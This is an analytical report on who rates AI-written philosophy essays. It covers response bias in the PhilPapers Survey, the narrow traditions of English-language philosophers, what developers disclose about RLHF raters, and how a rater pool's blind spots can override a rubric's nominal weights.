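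Bourget and Chalmers report in *Editors' thoughts* that perhaps the most common objection to the survey was its tilt towards certain traditions. Respondents from non-analytic traditions often said the questions made them feel somewhat alienated, and some analytic philosophers found the questions old-fashioned. The editors accepted the criticism as reasonable, apologised, and suggested that they could have relaxed the recognition test.

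They also explained their most controversial question, which asked respondents to rate seven philosophical methods, including conceptual analysis and formal philosophy. The list left out phenomenology, hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation), historical philosophy, cross-cultural philosophy and many others. They omitted some methods because they expected few people to choose them, and others because a low score might have looked like a verdict on a whole tradition. Phenomenology, for example, is both a method and a tradition. As a result, the survey provides little evidence of how many philosophers think close interpretation is a good way to do philosophy.

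A critical essay in The Point, an American magazine, argues that different questions wouldn't have solved the problem. The critic praises PhilPapers as a resource but objects to the survey's multiple-choice format, which treats philosophy as a set of clear questions with two or three possible answers each, and philosophers as people who argue for one of the answers. Much of the work the critic most values challenges the questions themselves. In "Eating Meat and Eating People", for example, Cora Diamond is plainly troubled by meat-eating but mostly argues that the familiar arguments against it rest on a misunderstanding of what is at stake. Iris Murdoch and Martha Nussbaum both thought that ethics has more to do with seeing a situation well than with choosing from a list of options. The critic is also unimpressed by the editors' reason for leaving out other traditions, which amounts to excluding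 them for being marginal.

The criticism of the format seems mostly right, though a little harsh. Respondents could answer that a question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter, and they could write in another view. But the main results group all of these answers under "other", so a philosopher who rejects a question on principle is counted with one who can't decide. Essay grading could have a similar problem. If an AI system is asked whether there is a lasting self and gives a good argument that the question is confused, a rater looking for a thesis and supporting premises may not know how to grade it.

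The choice of questions probably also affected who answered. Bourget and Chalmers checked for response bias, which is a difference between the people who agree to take part and the people who were asked. They estimated each invited philosopher's main field from their publications, then divided each field's share of the respondents by its share of the people invited. A ratio of 1 means that the field's members answered at the average rate.

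| Field | Questions, approximately | Share of respondents ÷ share of those invited |
|---|---:|---:|
| Metaphysics and epistemology | 50 | 1.54 |
| Science, logic and mathematics | 9 | 0.93 |
| Value theory | 30 | 0.89 |
| History of philosophy | 6 | 0.73 |
| Traditions | 0 | 0.51 |

"Traditions" is the PhilPapers heading for areas such as continental, Asian and African philosophy. Since 23% of the people invited completed the survey, these ratios imply a response rate of about 36% in metaphysics and epistemology, three times the 12% in traditions. Men were also more likely to respond than women, with a ratio of 1.12 for men and 0.77 for women.

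The simplest explanation is that people answer surveys about things they work on. The table fits this fairly well, although logicians and philosophers of science answered more often than the nine questions on their fields would suggest. Another 487 people agreed to take part but never finished, and their reasons are unknown. If interest is the explanation, organisers should expect a similar skew when they invite philosophers to grade essays. An email that offers "essays on personal identity, free will and scepticism" will probably attract a higher proportion of metaphysicians than there is on the mailing list. Payment might reduce the skew but probably wouldn't remove it.

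Interest also affected how many questions people answered. Everyone had to answer fifty and could choose to answer up to a hundred. Analytic philosophers tended to answer more and continental philosophers fewer, although both correlations were weak (0.12 and −0.13).

Letting respondents volunteer for extra questions noticeably changed the result of one question that matters for grading, which asked how philosophers prefer to study the history of their subject. One option was rational reconstruction, which roughly means restating an old argument in modern terms to see whether it works, and the other was a contextual approach, which reads the text in its historical setting. Among everyone who saw the question, including many volunteers, 49% endorsed reconstruction and 36% the contextual approach. Among the roughly 300 people randomly assigned it as one of their fifty compulsory questions, the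 split was 50% to 46%. When Bourget and Chalmers also adjusted for field and gender, the figures became 50% and 48%. With only 300 people, the remaining 2-point lead could be off by several points. Still, an organiser who relied on the first figures would have badly underestimated how many philosophers prefer the contextual approach.

Most results moved much less than this. For the forty questions that everyone had to answer, few adjusted figures differ from the originals by more than three points, which is reassuring for anyone using the survey to learn what English-speaking philosophers believe. But the adjustment can only give more weight to people who answered. If the specialists in Asian philosophy who replied are unusually comfortable with analytic questions, counting each of them twice won't show what specialists who didn't reply think. Reweighting also can't add people who weren't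 on the list.

### The change since 2009

The 2009 survey covered a narrower group, the staff of 99 departments. Bourget and Chalmers took most of these departments from the Philosophical Gourmet Report, which ranks philosophy departments in the English-speaking world by reputation. To measure change, they compared the 2009 respondents with respondents from 100 similar departments in 2020. The share who identified as continental fell from 3.8% to 1.8%.

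The drop is steep but involves few people. In the 2020 group, 1.8% of the 648 respondents is about a dozen people, compared with about 35 of the 931 respondents in 2009. The drop is probably not just chance, but some of it may come from a change in who was willing to answer, as Bourget and Chalmers warn. Continental philosophers who disliked the first survey had good reason to ignore the second, which repeated all the 2009 questions.

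The comparison between departments in the same year is more useful for recruiting. Continental philosophers made up 1.8% of respondents in the top-ranked group and 6.6% in the full survey, which included many less prestigious departments. Organisers often look for experts at famous universities such as Oxford, Princeton and New York University because their names make a pool look impressive. On these figures, recruiting only from top-ranked departments, instead of from the full range surveyed, would cut the expected number of continental raters by almost three-quarters.

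### Drawing twelve judges at random

Suppose a company wants twelve philosophers to judge AI-written essays, and chooses them at random to avoid favouring anyone. If a share $p$ of the people it draws from are continental, the chance that none of the twelve is continental is

$$(1-p)^{12}$$

Among the survey's respondents who named a tradition, $p$ is 0.066, so the chance is $0.934^{12}$, or about 44%. In the top-ranked departments, where the share is 1.8%, the chance is about 80%.

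These are shares of respondents, and continental philosophers may make up a larger share of everyone invited. If they responded at the same rate as other specialists in traditions, their share of those invited would be about 13% (6.6% ÷ 0.51). This estimate is crude because some people who call themselves continental publish mostly on ethics or politics, where response rates were higher. The true share of those invited is probably between 7% and 13%.

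| Drawn from | Continental share | No continental judge among 12 | At least two | Judges needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Respondents in top-ranked departments | 1.8% | 80% | 2% | 165 |
| All respondents | 6.6% | 44% | 19% | 44 |
| Everyone invited, if the rough estimate is right | 13% | 19% | 47% | 22 |

The "at least two" column matters because organisers with only one continental judge can't tell whether a low mark reflects the essay or the judge. With two, they can at least see whether the judges agree. A random draw from all respondents would include two or more continental judges only about one time in five.

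The row for everyone invited is also optimistic in practice, because some of the twelve people a company draws will decline. If it keeps drawing until twelve accept, and the same kinds of people decline as in the survey, the panel will resemble the survey's respondents more than it resembles everyone invited.

By contrast, analytic philosophers would hold at least seven of the twelve seats more than 99% of the time in a random draw from all respondents. The odds of drawing suitable judges are worse for essay B than for continental work. If the 15 respondents who identified with Nagarjuna were the only suitable judges, which is surely too strict an assumption, a random panel of twelve would include none of them about 90% of the time. With a panel this small, organisers who need judges from a minority tradition have to recruit them deliberately.

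### Doctorates, posts and advertisements

Hiring data show who is entering the profession and include some people the survey missed. The main source is Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis (APDA), a project that follows philosophy graduates into their careers. In *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, its co-director Jennings (2026) reports on 6,314 people who earned doctorates between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 40% had found permanent academic jobs, 34% were in temporary ones, 17% worked outside universities, and the rest were untraced. Limiting an expert pool to people with permanent academic jobs would therefore exclude most people who recently earned a philosophy doctorate.

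Daily Nous' *New Placement Data* (2024) reports that graduates who specialised in certain philosophical traditions and areas of value theory were doing better at finding permanent jobs than those in more mainstream and formal areas. Daily Nous' *Placement & AOS* reports a similar pattern in APDA's figures for 2021 to 2026 graduates. The 1,125 graduates in value theory or in history and traditions had a higher rate of permanent placement than the 864 in language, epistemology, metaphysics and mind or in science, logic and mathematics.

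This is weak evidence that departments are becoming more pluralist. A placement rate is the share of a field's graduates who find jobs, so a tiny field can have an excellent rate and still supply very few philosophers. The grouping also combines people who work on medical ethics or Plato with people who work on Buddhist logic, so the figures would look the same if ethicists were getting nearly all of the extra jobs.

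Even a real change in hiring would take years to alter the pool. Bradburn and colleagues estimated that American departments made 410 permanent appointments for 2023–24 and had about 5,700 tenured and tenure-track staff. At that rate, new appointments would take about seven years to make up half of the permanent staff, even if none of the new hires left.

APDA also asks current students and recent graduates to choose up to five keywords for their doctoral programme. "Analytic" made up 12% of all keyword choices in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, while "race" fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. Because people can choose several keywords, the 12% understates how many of them chose "analytic". If everybody chose five, a keyword that everyone picked would make up only 20% of the choices, so 12% would mean that about 60% of people had picked "analytic". If people chose four on average, it would be about 48%. Either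 way, roughly half of them thought it one of the most important things to mention about their programme. Some of the others may have attended programmes so thoroughly analytic that it didn't seem worth mentioning.

Few doctoral programmes seem to train specialists in non-Western philosophy. *Department of European and American Philosophy* (OmieWise, 2016), a post on the forum MetaFilter, quotes a 2016 *New York Times* article by Jay Garfield and Bryan Van Norden, who both work on Asian philosophy. They found that only 15% of the top 50 doctoral programmes in the English-speaking world had any regular faculty member who taught non-Western philosophy. That is seven or eight programmes, counting every tradition from Confucian ethics to African political thought. If each had one or two such teachers, the fifty together had perhaps a dozen, and only some of them would have known Buddhist texts.

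Garfield and Van Norden suggested that departments with only Western courses should rename themselves "Department of European and American Philosophy". The philosopher Brian Leiter disagreed in *Anglophone departments aren't "Departments of European and American Philosophy"* (Leiter Reports, 2016), though he sympathised with their wish to see their fields less neglected. *To Be a Department of Philosophy* (2022), a guest post on Daily Nous, still described the vast majority of American departments as teaching only the Anglo-European strand of philosophy. The count is now ten years old, and a few appointments could have changed it a lot. It covers only the most prestigious programmes, and specialists may be more common elsewhere.

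Job advertisements provide more recent data on one growing field. *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026) searched for AI and related terms in the advertisements on PhilJobs, the main site for academic philosophy jobs in the English-speaking world. The share of advertisements containing these terms rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. The search had errors in both directions, but the write-up estimates the uncertainty in any given year at 10–15%, which is far too small to explain the rise.

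The advertisements seemed to draw little on historical or non-analytic traditions. The main evidence is that only about 14% of the AI advertisements also mentioned the philosophy of technology, a field rooted in phenomenology and critical theory, where Heidegger and Hannah Arendt are standard reading. This evidence is indirect, since a department that advertises for "ethics of AI" may be happy to hire a phenomenologist. But companies looking for philosophers to grade AI-written essays will probably start with people who already work on AI. If those people are mostly analytic, the pool of graders could be narrower than the profession even before anyone considers which traditions to include.

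### What English-language philosophers read

A rater labelled analytic can still know other traditions from reading, so it matters what philosophers read. Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2018) measured this in *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* by counting citations. They examined 3,556 citations in 93 articles from recent issues of the twelve journals that philosophers had ranked highest in a blog poll. They recorded each cited work's original language, so an English translation of Kant counted as German.

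Works originally in English made up 97% of the citations. The other 3% covered all works originally in other languages, including those of Plato, Descartes, Kant, Nietzsche and Foucault. Nearly three-quarters of the articles cited nothing that had first appeared in another language. Of the 2,166 citations to work from the twenty-first century, only one was to a work not originally in English.

The language of a source doesn't show which tradition it belongs to. A modern English book on Nagarjuna counts as an English source, and so does an American phenomenologist's book on Husserl. An article could therefore engage closely with Buddhist philosophy and still appear insular by this measure. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also mention an earlier count that bears more directly on tradition. In that count, three of the leading journals, *Mind*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Philosophical Review*,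 each published on average only one article a year that even mentioned Nietzsche, Heidegger, Sartre, Foucault or Derrida. Anyone who follows these journals could go a long time without having to judge continental work.

The people who run these journals are concentrated in the same few countries. Of 562 editorial board members at fifteen leading English-language journals, 96% worked in English-speaking countries and 67% in the US. Only 24 worked anywhere else, 13 of them at *Synthese*. At the other fourteen journals, about 2% of editors did. Four editors worked outside both Europe and the English-speaking countries. The study counted only where editors worked, and many grew up elsewhere. Still, organisers who use publication in a leading journal as a test of expertise are relying on this group's judgement.

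Philosophers who write in languages other than English cite work in foreign languages much more often. Schwitzgebel and colleagues examined fifteen leading Chinese-language journals. Excluding the three that specialise in the history of Chinese philosophy, 44% of citations were to works originally in English and 32% to works originally in Chinese. In twelve leading Spanish-language journals, 44% were to English works and 20% to Spanish ones. In a looser sample of articles in French, German, Italian and other European languages, 44% of citations were to works in the article's own language and 30% to works in English.

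The Chinese specialist journals were an exception, with 98% of their citations going to Chinese works. So English speakers aren't the only ones who cite a narrow range of work, although the English-language journals were supposed to cover philosophy in general, while the Chinese ones had a narrow subject.

A philosopher in Beijing or Buenos Aires is therefore much more likely to know recent English-language work than an American philosopher is to know recent work in Chinese or Spanish. This is useful for a pluralist rubric, because raters from outside the English-speaking world could often grade both essay A, the one with numbered premises, and work from their own traditions, whereas few Americans could grade both. These raters are also the most likely to be missing from a pool recruited through English-language lists. They would need to read the essays in English, or the organisers would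 need to provide good translations, but the Chinese philosophers in the sample already cited most of their English sources in the original.

### Philosophers outside the English-speaking world

Neither the survey nor APDA counts the philosophers of China, India, Latin America or continental Europe, and none of these sources has a headcount for those places comparable to the American one. There are only a few hints about how many philosophers the English-language data leave out.

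About 27% of the journals in the PhilPapers database publish in languages other than English. Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because the database contained only one of the fifteen leading Chinese journals they examined. Jennings covers 149 doctoral programmes, mainly English-language ones, and lists 65 more that APDA contacts but doesn't yet have the data to cover. Those include Humboldt University in Berlin, Pantheon-Sorbonne in Paris, the National Autonomous University of Mexico and the University of Buenos Aires. Jobs outside the English-speaking world often go through government systems or regional sites that the count of AI advertisements didn't search.

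Opening a survey to everyone doesn't fill the gap either. PhilPapers let anyone take the 2009 survey, including students and people with no philosophical affiliation, and 3,226 people did. The US, the UK, Canada and Australia were still the most common nationalities, and analytic was still the most common tradition. A notice in English on an English-language philosophy site mostly reaches people who already read the site.

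The estimated share of analytic philosophers depends heavily on how many people the survey's list leaves out and what they are like. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are as many philosophers outside the list as on it, and that 20% of those outside would call themselves analytic. If the 84% figure holds for those on the list, then about 52% of the world's philosophers are analytic. If there are three times as many outside the list, the figure is 36%. Many of the people outside it might also reject the choice of labels. A scholar of classical Indian logic in Varanasi, who analyses arguments through commentaries on Sanskrit texts, could reasonably tick "analytic", "other tradition" or nothing at all.

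## What is known about crowdworkers and contract raters

Crowdworkers and freelance contractors, not professional philosophers, produced the preference labels that shaped early AI assistants. They compared answers to all kinds of requests, including some philosophical ones. OpenAI and Anthropic described these workers in some detail in 2022, but developers disclose much less about the people who do this work now.

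### OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how they were selected. Candidates ranked several answers to the same request by overall quality and flagged sensitive text, such as violent or political passages. OpenAI's researchers did the same tasks and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. None of these tests measured knowledge of an academic subject. The cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective.

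Nineteen of the contractors, about half of them, answered a voluntary survey. Judging by the published percentages, they included four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Two had finished their education at high school, ten had an undergraduate degree, seven had a master's and none had a doctorate. The published results don't give the subjects of the degrees, so one or two could be in philosophy.

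OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That is about the rate expected if five in six raters preferred the same answer in every pair, since $(5/6)^2 + (1/6)^2 \approx 0.72$. OpenAI also hired an unscreened group from the same companies, whose members agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. This is weak evidence against screening, because the two groups may have rated different material. OpenAI collected only one person's opinion on most comparisons, so the training data rarely recorded disagreement.

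Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well a reward model trained on some contractors' choices predicted the choices of others. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors in the training groups and 69.6% for those left out, so the result didn't depend much on which of these contractors supplied the labels. But the contractors all came through the same companies and the same screening, so the experiment can't show whether the reward model would predict philosophers' choices.

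Few of the requests called for philosophy. About 365 of the 33,207 requests in the reward model's training set (1.1%) asked for a moral judgement. OpenAI generally told contractors to skip items that needed expertise they lacked. This was sensible, but it meant a question about Nagarjuna would probably get no label, or get one from somebody who overestimated their knowledge.

A model can still learn a way of writing philosophy from labels on other subjects. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its training data. Its raters' general preferences presumably carried over to philosophy. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked raters to favour answers that were clear and did not ramble. In borderline cases, it told them to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

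OpenAI also told raters to reward "epistemic humility", roughly, admitting the limits of one's knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. A model that hedges like this may well answer "Is there a lasting self?" with a list of views and no argument for any of them.

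### Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues recruited raters mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site for small paid tasks. They invited only US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification. They had also tried MTurk's international workers and found the quality considerably lower, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. They hired some other raters on Upwork.

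Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Bai and colleagues guessed that workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges. They read conversations by the twenty or so most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They didn't select workers for agreeing with anyone. Together with people from Upwork, the workers they kept formed a group of about thirty "select" workers. The method probably favoured people who enjoy discussing ideas, but it didn't test whether they could tell a good argument from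 a bad one.

In a survey of 28 select workers, 19 were white, 23 were aged 25 to 44, and 20 had at least a college degree. Four of those 20 had a graduate or professional degree, a category that doesn't separate doctorates from other advanced degrees. Among 115 other workers, who mainly did the harmful-reply task, 82% were white and 64% had at least a college degree.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues considered this poor, but they found that agreement was a bad guide to quality. When they had workers review each other's conversations, people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between two replies was harder. Philosophy is presumably one of those topics, so a low score could reflect the subject rather than the rater. Screening raters by agreement is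 still common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the training method, describes agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard criteria.

Pay also affected whose preferences counted most. The select group had similar numbers of people from MTurk and Upwork, but the MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of each week's comparisons. They were paid per task instead of per hour, which gave them a reason to work fast and would give someone grading long philosophy essays a reason to skim.

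These figures are best taken from the two original papers, because later papers have misreported both. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, says 53% of OpenAI's contractors were in Southeast Asia, but 53% is the share of survey respondents who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe Anthropic's 63% as agreement among its raters, but it was agreement between raters and researchers.

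A company's pool of raters can also change quickly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, surveyed 21 of its raters and found that they were more likely to be white and American. Two years later, most respondents to the InstructGPT survey were neither white nor American.

### What developers disclose now

Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation for six families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT up to GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude up to Claude 4, with ten questions, one of which was how the developers hired, selected and prepared their raters. Most of the information came from early papers. OpenAI had published nothing further about its raters for GPT-4 or later models. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and described testing some of the people who worked on it for grammar, reading comprehension and judgement on sensitive topics,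 but it did not give their number or demographics. Google's documents for Gemma and Alibaba's for Qwen did not describe how the companies hired raters.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, still has only two sentences on crowdworkers in more than 200 pages. Anthropic writes that it works with "data work platforms", whose workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. It adds that it uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working conditions. It doesn't give the number of workers, their countries, education or pay, or any subject they have studied.

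The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The summaries are mainly meant to help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection, which helps explain why they reveal little about raters. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the types of text but not who expressed the preferences, and the form has no heading for this information. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that many summaries are hard to find, vague or incomplete, and that 46 models seem to have none.

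Anthropic's summary also mentions users and employees. Users' chats may become training data if they click a feedback button or otherwise allow it, and Anthropic may also use data from its employees' use of internal models. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two replies, and presume that OpenAI trains later reward models on such choices. Users who give this kind of feedback are self-selected. Some could be philosophy professors, but a company may know very little about their education.

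There are innocent explanations for the silence. The 2022 papers were research reports on a new method, so readers needed to know how the researchers had collected the data, while a system card mainly covers what a model can do and how safe it is. Developers also rely increasingly on feedback from other AI models, as Chalkidis notes, so human raters may matter less than they did, but outsiders can't tell how much less without figures. Chalkidis worries that the silence hides the labour involved.

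Lodoen and Orchard object that raters' choices set norms for good writing, which users then meet without seeing that anyone set them. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay on free will sees one way to write such an essay and can't find out whose preferences favoured it. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how much raters changed any model's style, but OpenAI's experience with hedging suggests that the effect can be noticeable.

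### The market for specialist raters

Some developers have moved from general crowdworkers towards specialists. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 general annotators. xAI said it would increase its team of specialist "AI tutors" tenfold and recruit in fields including science, finance, medicine and safety. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that its network had more than 30,000 people, who earned over $85 an hour on average.

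Neither the two companies' figures nor the developers' documents described above show how many of these specialists have philosophy degrees or what philosophers are paid. Average pay across doctors, lawyers and engineers is a poor guide to what a philosopher earns. Companies might ask philosophers to compare essays, write model answers, draw up rubrics or check other raters' work, but it is unclear which. The task matters because one philosopher who writes a rubric could have more influence than a hundred who compare essays.

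Hiring specialists would help with some of the weaknesses of a general pool, whose raters have little training in any philosophical tradition. A philosopher of mind is far more likely than a random contractor to notice that an essay has misdescribed functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. But a company that recruits in English and asks for a doctorate will probably get raters like the respondents to the PhilPapers Survey, 84% of whom called themselves analytic, so most of their training would be in a single tradition.

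### Datasets with raters from more countries

Researchers have also tried to recruit raters from more countries and backgrounds. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples from the UK and the US chosen to match the census. The participants described themselves and their values, then had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies. Each score stays linked to the person who gave it, so researchers can recalculate the results for a different mix of people, which they can't do with OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 papers.

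Older participants more often discussed elections and travel, while younger ones more often discussed relationships and looking for work. People in most regions outside the US asked about abortion less often than Americans did. These groups also ranked the models differently, so the choice of participants affected which model ranked highest. But the conversations were in English, and the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

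Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries but contains far more comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*. They first surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. They then collected almost 200,000 comparisons from raters in the same five countries.

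If the answers on offer all express similar values, a diverse pool of raters can't reveal what it disagrees about. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model write sets of deliberately contrasting answers. The same problem arises in philosophy. Suppose a company asks raters from fifty countries to compare two essays on the self, and both argue by numbered premises. A rater who would have preferred a close reading of the chariot dialogue can record only which of the two analytic essays they disliked less.

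Both projects focused on differences in values, demographics and opinions about AI, which are reasonable things to sample if the aim is an assistant that suits many kinds of people. Neither set out to recruit philosophers, and sampling for these differences doesn't ensure that raters have specialist skills, such as knowing how to read a Sanskrit commentary.

### What a general pool can judge in philosophy

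A general pool of raters can judge quite a lot about a philosophical essay. Most educated adults can tell whether it answers the question, whether they can follow it, whether it obviously contradicts itself and whether its examples help. They can also show better than philosophers can what ordinary readers think of it. When a score depends on what the average human would find intuitive, as it sometimes did for Cooper and colleagues, a few hundred crowdworkers would be much better evidence than a small group of metaphysicians.

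These raters will have more trouble with faults that take knowledge to see. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to check facts, but the workers still often preferred replies with broken web links. Anyone can test a link in a few seconds. Checking whether essay B invented a line of the Buddhist dialogue takes much longer, and checking whether it mistranslated a key term requires knowing the language.

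Reward models trained on such choices can have the same problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked how American presidential elections work. One reply was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with several errors, including the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the fluent one much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies but had trained the reward model only on replies by AI models, so the example may exaggerate the weakness. Still, a confident but wrong summary of Nagarjuna's argument would be a similar case.

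A general pool of raters would probably hurt essay A less than essay B, because essay A numbers its premises and a careful reader can check some of its steps without special training. But the same reader couldn't tell whether its counterexample was new or had been standard for forty years. Both essays might also lose to a shorter, friendlier one that surveys the main views and leaves the decision to the reader. Although a philosophy journal would reject that essay, it would be a good answer for many people who ask a chatbot the question.

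### Why diversity by country doesn't cover traditions

Recruiting raters from many countries does not ensure that a pool covers the world's philosophical traditions, because nationality is no evidence that someone has studied their country's philosophy. The InstructGPT respondents came from ten countries on five continents, but none had a doctorate in any subject. An Indian contractor with an accounting degree is about as well prepared to grade a commentary on a Sanskrit text as an American contractor with the same degree.

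Trained philosophers are also so rare that even a large random sample may miss them. Bradburn and colleagues estimated that there were 8,620 philosophy teachers, or roughly one for every 30,000 American adults. The table repeats the earlier calculation for a panel of twelve, using pools about as large as those in InstructGPT, PRISM and Meta's survey. The last column is based on a guess that ten times as many people have suitable training as teach philosophy.

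| People drawn at random | Chance of nobody trained, if 1 in 30,000 is | Chance of nobody trained, if 1 in 3,000 is |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 61% |
| 15,000 | 61% | under 1% |

The true chances of finding someone with philosophical training are probably better than those in the table, because real pools aren't random samples of the public. Their members are often better educated, and people with philosophy degrees may be unusually willing to compare essays for money. But the table includes training in any tradition, and people who can judge Buddhist or Africana philosophy are much rarer.

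The few trained people in a pool also may not see the essays that require their training. At one trained person in 3,000, a pool of 15,000 would include about five. If three members chosen at random graded each essay, only about one essay in a thousand would reach any of the five.

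## How the pool can override the rubric

Raters who can't judge one of a rubric's criteria may reverse the result, even if they all follow the instructions. The hypothetical example below uses the two essays on the self. Essay A argues by numbered premises, essay B interprets the chariot dialogue, and the rubric gives half the marks to rigour and half to interpretation. The first two rows show scores from raters who know both traditions well. The last two show scores from raters who judge rigour equally well but can barely tell a good interpretation from a bad one.

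| Raters | Essay | Rigour | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Know both traditions | A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Know both traditions | B | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Can't judge interpretation | A | 80 | 71.25 | 75.6 |
| Can't judge interpretation | B | 60 | 78.75 | 69.4 |

The second group is unsure about interpretation, so its marks for interpretation are only a quarter as far from the midpoint of 75 as 60 and 90 are. Essay B wins by 5 points with the first group and loses by about 6 with the second.

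Both groups think essay A is more rigorous and essay B is the better interpretation. An organiser who checked only which essay won on each criterion would find no difference between the groups. Essay B loses in the second group because those raters can't see how much better B's interpretation is.

The raters don't have to be this bad for essay B to lose. Essay B is 20 points behind on rigour and 30 ahead on interpretation. If raters detect a fraction $k$ of that 30-point gap, essay B's lead is

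$$\frac{30k-20}{2}=15k-10$$

so it wins only if they detect more than two-thirds of the gap. In a pool that mixes the two kinds of rater, more than five in nine must know both traditions. If only a fifth do, and the same three randomly chosen raters grade both essays, essay B needs at least two of the three to know both. That happens about 10% of the time.

### Nominal and effective weights

Testing specialists have long known that a criterion's stated weight can differ from its weight in practice. Brennan (2022), in *Utility Indexes for Composite Scores*, calls the weights that the user specifies "nominal weights". A criterion's effective weight is its share of the differences in final scores. If every essay gets 75 for interpretation, that criterion's effective weight is zero, because it adds the same amount to every total.

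What matters is how widely the scores on each criterion are spread. If scores on the criteria are unrelated to one another, the effective weight of criterion $c$ is

$$\frac{w_c^2\,\sigma_c^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}$$

where $w_c$ is its nominal weight and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the essays' scores on it. Suppose that a pool grades several hundred essays with equal nominal weights, and the standard deviation is 20 for rigour and 5 for interpretation. Rigour then accounts for $400/(400+25)$, or 94%, of the variance in final scores, and interpretation for 6%. The effect is this large because the formula squares the spread, so a quarter of the spread counts for only a sixteenth as much.

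Scores on different criteria are usually correlated, because raters who like an essay tend to give it higher marks on every criterion. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a criterion's contribution is unambiguous only if the criteria are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 in the example, the two criteria share some of the variance, and splitting that shared part evenly raises interpretation's share to 14%. But if raters gave high marks for interpretation because they had enjoyed the argument, most of that increase is rigour counted a second time.

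An obvious remedy is to raise the nominal weight of interpretation. With weights of 20% for rigour and 80% for interpretation, the two criteria have equal effective weights in the uncorrelated example, and essay B beats essay A by 75 to 73 even with the second group's scores. This works only if the small differences in interpretation scores reflect real differences between the essays. If they are mostly guesswork, the new weights magnify the guesswork. The scores may also be close because the essays are about equally good at interpretation. Somebody who can judge interpretation has to read some of the essays to find out which is the case.

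### The same words, read differently

Raters can also change the standard when they feel sure about every criterion, because they understand words such as "clear" and "rigorous" through their training. Suppose a group of analytic philosophers takes rigour to require explicit premises, and so gives essay B 45 for rigour instead of 60. Even with the full 90 for interpretation, essay B's total falls to 67.5, and essay A wins with 70.

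*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with the word "helpful". One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking people to rate the same answer twice won't reveal this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent. A philosopher who always reads "rigorous" as "formally valid" would pass the same check.

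An experiment on fiction shows how much two groups of judges can disagree. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate acclaimed authors in passages of a few hundred words. AI models did the same task. The writers and 131 college-educated people recruited online then compared the human passages with the AI ones, and no writer judged their own work. Nobody told the judges that any of the passages came from an AI.

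When the models worked only from examples and instructions, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges preferred the AI's. Both groups had answered the same questions, but the lay judges mostly cited flow, organisation and clarity as their reasons, while the writers discussed voice, imagery, syntax and the characters' inner lives.

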